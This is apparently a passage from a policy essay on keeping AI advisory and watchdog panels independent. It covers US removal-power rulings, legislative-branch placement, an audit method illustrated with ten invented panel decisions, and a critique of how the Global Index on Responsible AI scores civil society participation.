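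The Cyber Safety Review Board disappeared more abruptly. It investigated serious hacking incidents for the Department of Homeland Security, and its members were officials and security specialists, many of them from companies. In 2024 it blamed avoidable mistakes at Microsoft for an intrusion in which Chinese hackers had read American officials' email. That December it began to investigate how another Chinese group had broken into American telephone companies. In January 2025 the department dismissed the board's members in the same mass dismissal of advisers that ended its AI board. The dismissal covered every advisory committee, so it is not evidence that anyone was trying to stop this investigation, but it ended the investigation before the members could report their findings.

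The main argument for letting presidents do this is accountability. Voters elect the president, so the people who exercise presidential power should answer to the president. The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Victory! SCOTUS Upends Humphrey’s Executor, Restores President’s Power to Remove Officers* (2026) quotes with approval Chief Justice Roberts, who wrote of the president that neither Congress nor the courts may "saddle him with those with whom he cannot work". This is persuasive for personal advisers, because a president who distrusts them will ignore them, and forcing them on the president would improve nothing.

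The argument is much less persuasive for a watchdog. The privacy board advises Congress as well as the president, and Congress can hardly rely on an adviser whom the president may dismiss for criticising the government. Voters also cannot hold a president responsible for a secret programme unless somebody independent tells them whether it is lawful. The president, who can still reject the advice, loses little by keeping the critic. The power of removal also has limits. On the same day as its trade commission ruling, the Supreme Court held 5–4 that Trump had improperly tried to remove a governor of the Federal Reserve.

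These rulings make it harder to give an American AI panel both real power and secure membership. Its statute should state plainly that the president may remove members only for misconduct or neglect. Even this might not protect a panel that can delay a model's release, since judges may regard that as executive power. A panel that only advises has a better chance. In December 2025 the D.C. Circuit suggested that removal protection might survive for purely advisory agencies (National Law Review), though it was interpreting the precedent that the Supreme Court has since overturned.

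Congress could avoid much of the problem by putting the panel in the legislative branch. For example, congressional leaders appoint the members of the commission that advises them on security and trade with China, so the president can't dismiss them. The executive branch would still hold the secrets, so the law would also have to give the panel a right to see documents.

Any panel should have a successor to take over its unfinished work. If the panel closes or loses its quorum, its files could pass to Congress's auditors, who would have to complete each open investigation or explain publicly why they had not. This would make it harder to stop an inquiry by abolishing the panel. Legislators should also watch for unfilled seats and cancelled meetings, which often come before a formal closure.

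### An audit of ten decisions

An auditor can look for most of these problems by asking four questions about each decision. Did officials tell participants about the decision before making it? Did the participants see the evidence? Did officials answer their advice in writing? Did anything change? It also helps to record whether participants asked for a change, because if they didn't, the lack of change doesn't show that officials ignored them.

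The ten decisions below are invented. They cover the first year of an imaginary advisory panel.

| Decision | Told before? | Saw the evidence? | Written answer? | Asked for a change? | Decision changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Early-access list, model A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Release of model A | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 3. Threshold for a new hacking test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
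| 4. Emergency withdrawal of model B | No | No | No | No | No |
| 5. Renewal of that withdrawal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Early-access list, model C | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 7. Early-access list, model D | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| 8. New test methods | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 9. Release of model C | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 10. Restriction of model E | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

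The panel asked for a change in seven of the ten decisions, and officials changed two. In decisions 2 and 9, the panel had seen the evidence and agreed with the officials, so the lack of change there does not indicate failure. In decisions 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9, officials told the panel in time, showed it the evidence and answered it. The panel got two of the three changes it asked for in those cases, and none of the four it asked for in the other five.

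This suggests that the panel has influence when officials follow the procedure, so the procedure is the first thing to fix. But seven requests is a small sample. If the two successes had been random, both would have been among the three properly handled requests about 14% of the time (3/7 × 2/6). A second year of records would help show whether the pattern holds.

A low rate of change can also hide influence. Suppose officials planned to restrict a model for 60 days, but cut the period to 30 before showing the panel the plan because they expected it to object. The panel approves, and the audit records no change. To catch this, the auditor needs dated drafts from before the panel saw anything. The rate may also be low because the panel was wrong. In decision 3, the panel may have wanted a threshold so low that ordinary programming tools would have crossed it, in which case officials were right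 to refuse. The auditor therefore has to read the written answers as well as count them.

The rate at which officials accept a panel's requests can overstate its influence. Officials could add an absurd condition to every plan and remove it when the panel complains, and a timid panel could ask only for changes it knows officials will accept.

The auditor should take the list of decisions from the officials' records. Nobody told the panel about decision 4, so an audit based on the panel's minutes might miss it and make the officials look better than they were. To detect capture, the auditor should also count the companies' requests. If companies asked for nine changes to the same ten decisions and got seven, the panel's two out of seven would look much worse. A sudden fall in the panel's requests could mean that officials have improved or that members have become afraid, and the private interviews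 could help show which. A body outside the department, such as a national audit office, should run the audit so that it continues even if the government abolishes the panel.

### What the Global Index measures

Researchers for the second edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI compared 135 countries and found that only 36, or 27%, had working mechanisms for civil society to take part in governing AI (Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*). They checked whether each government had consulted civil society organisations on its national AI policy, whether the policy provided for them to stay involved, and whether any such arrangement was operating.

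*Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) is useful for finding countries with no arrangement at all. It is much less useful for judging an existing arrangement because, by its own account, it does not assess whether measures achieve their aims. Its researchers also rely on public evidence, so they could easily miss what happens in a closed review.

The scoring gives participation little weight. Civil society engagement makes up 10% of each of five equally weighted parts. In one part, the indicator for government mechanisms accounts for all of that 10%, so it determines 2% of a country's score before penalties (0.10 × 0.20). Each law or policy also gets a separate score out of 16, with one point for whether there was any consultation, so a week-long consultation like Colombia's could earn as much as Australia's nine-week one. A law that exempts defence and security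 loses only a tenth of its score, although the exemption could cover most decisions about restricting frontier models.

The index also relies on evidence collected only up to 30 September 2025, about eight months before the United States set up its reviews of frontier models. A future edition could apply the four audit questions to a few real decisions in each country. That would take more work than checking whether a mechanism exists, and some governments would refuse to open their records, but the researchers could publish those refusals.
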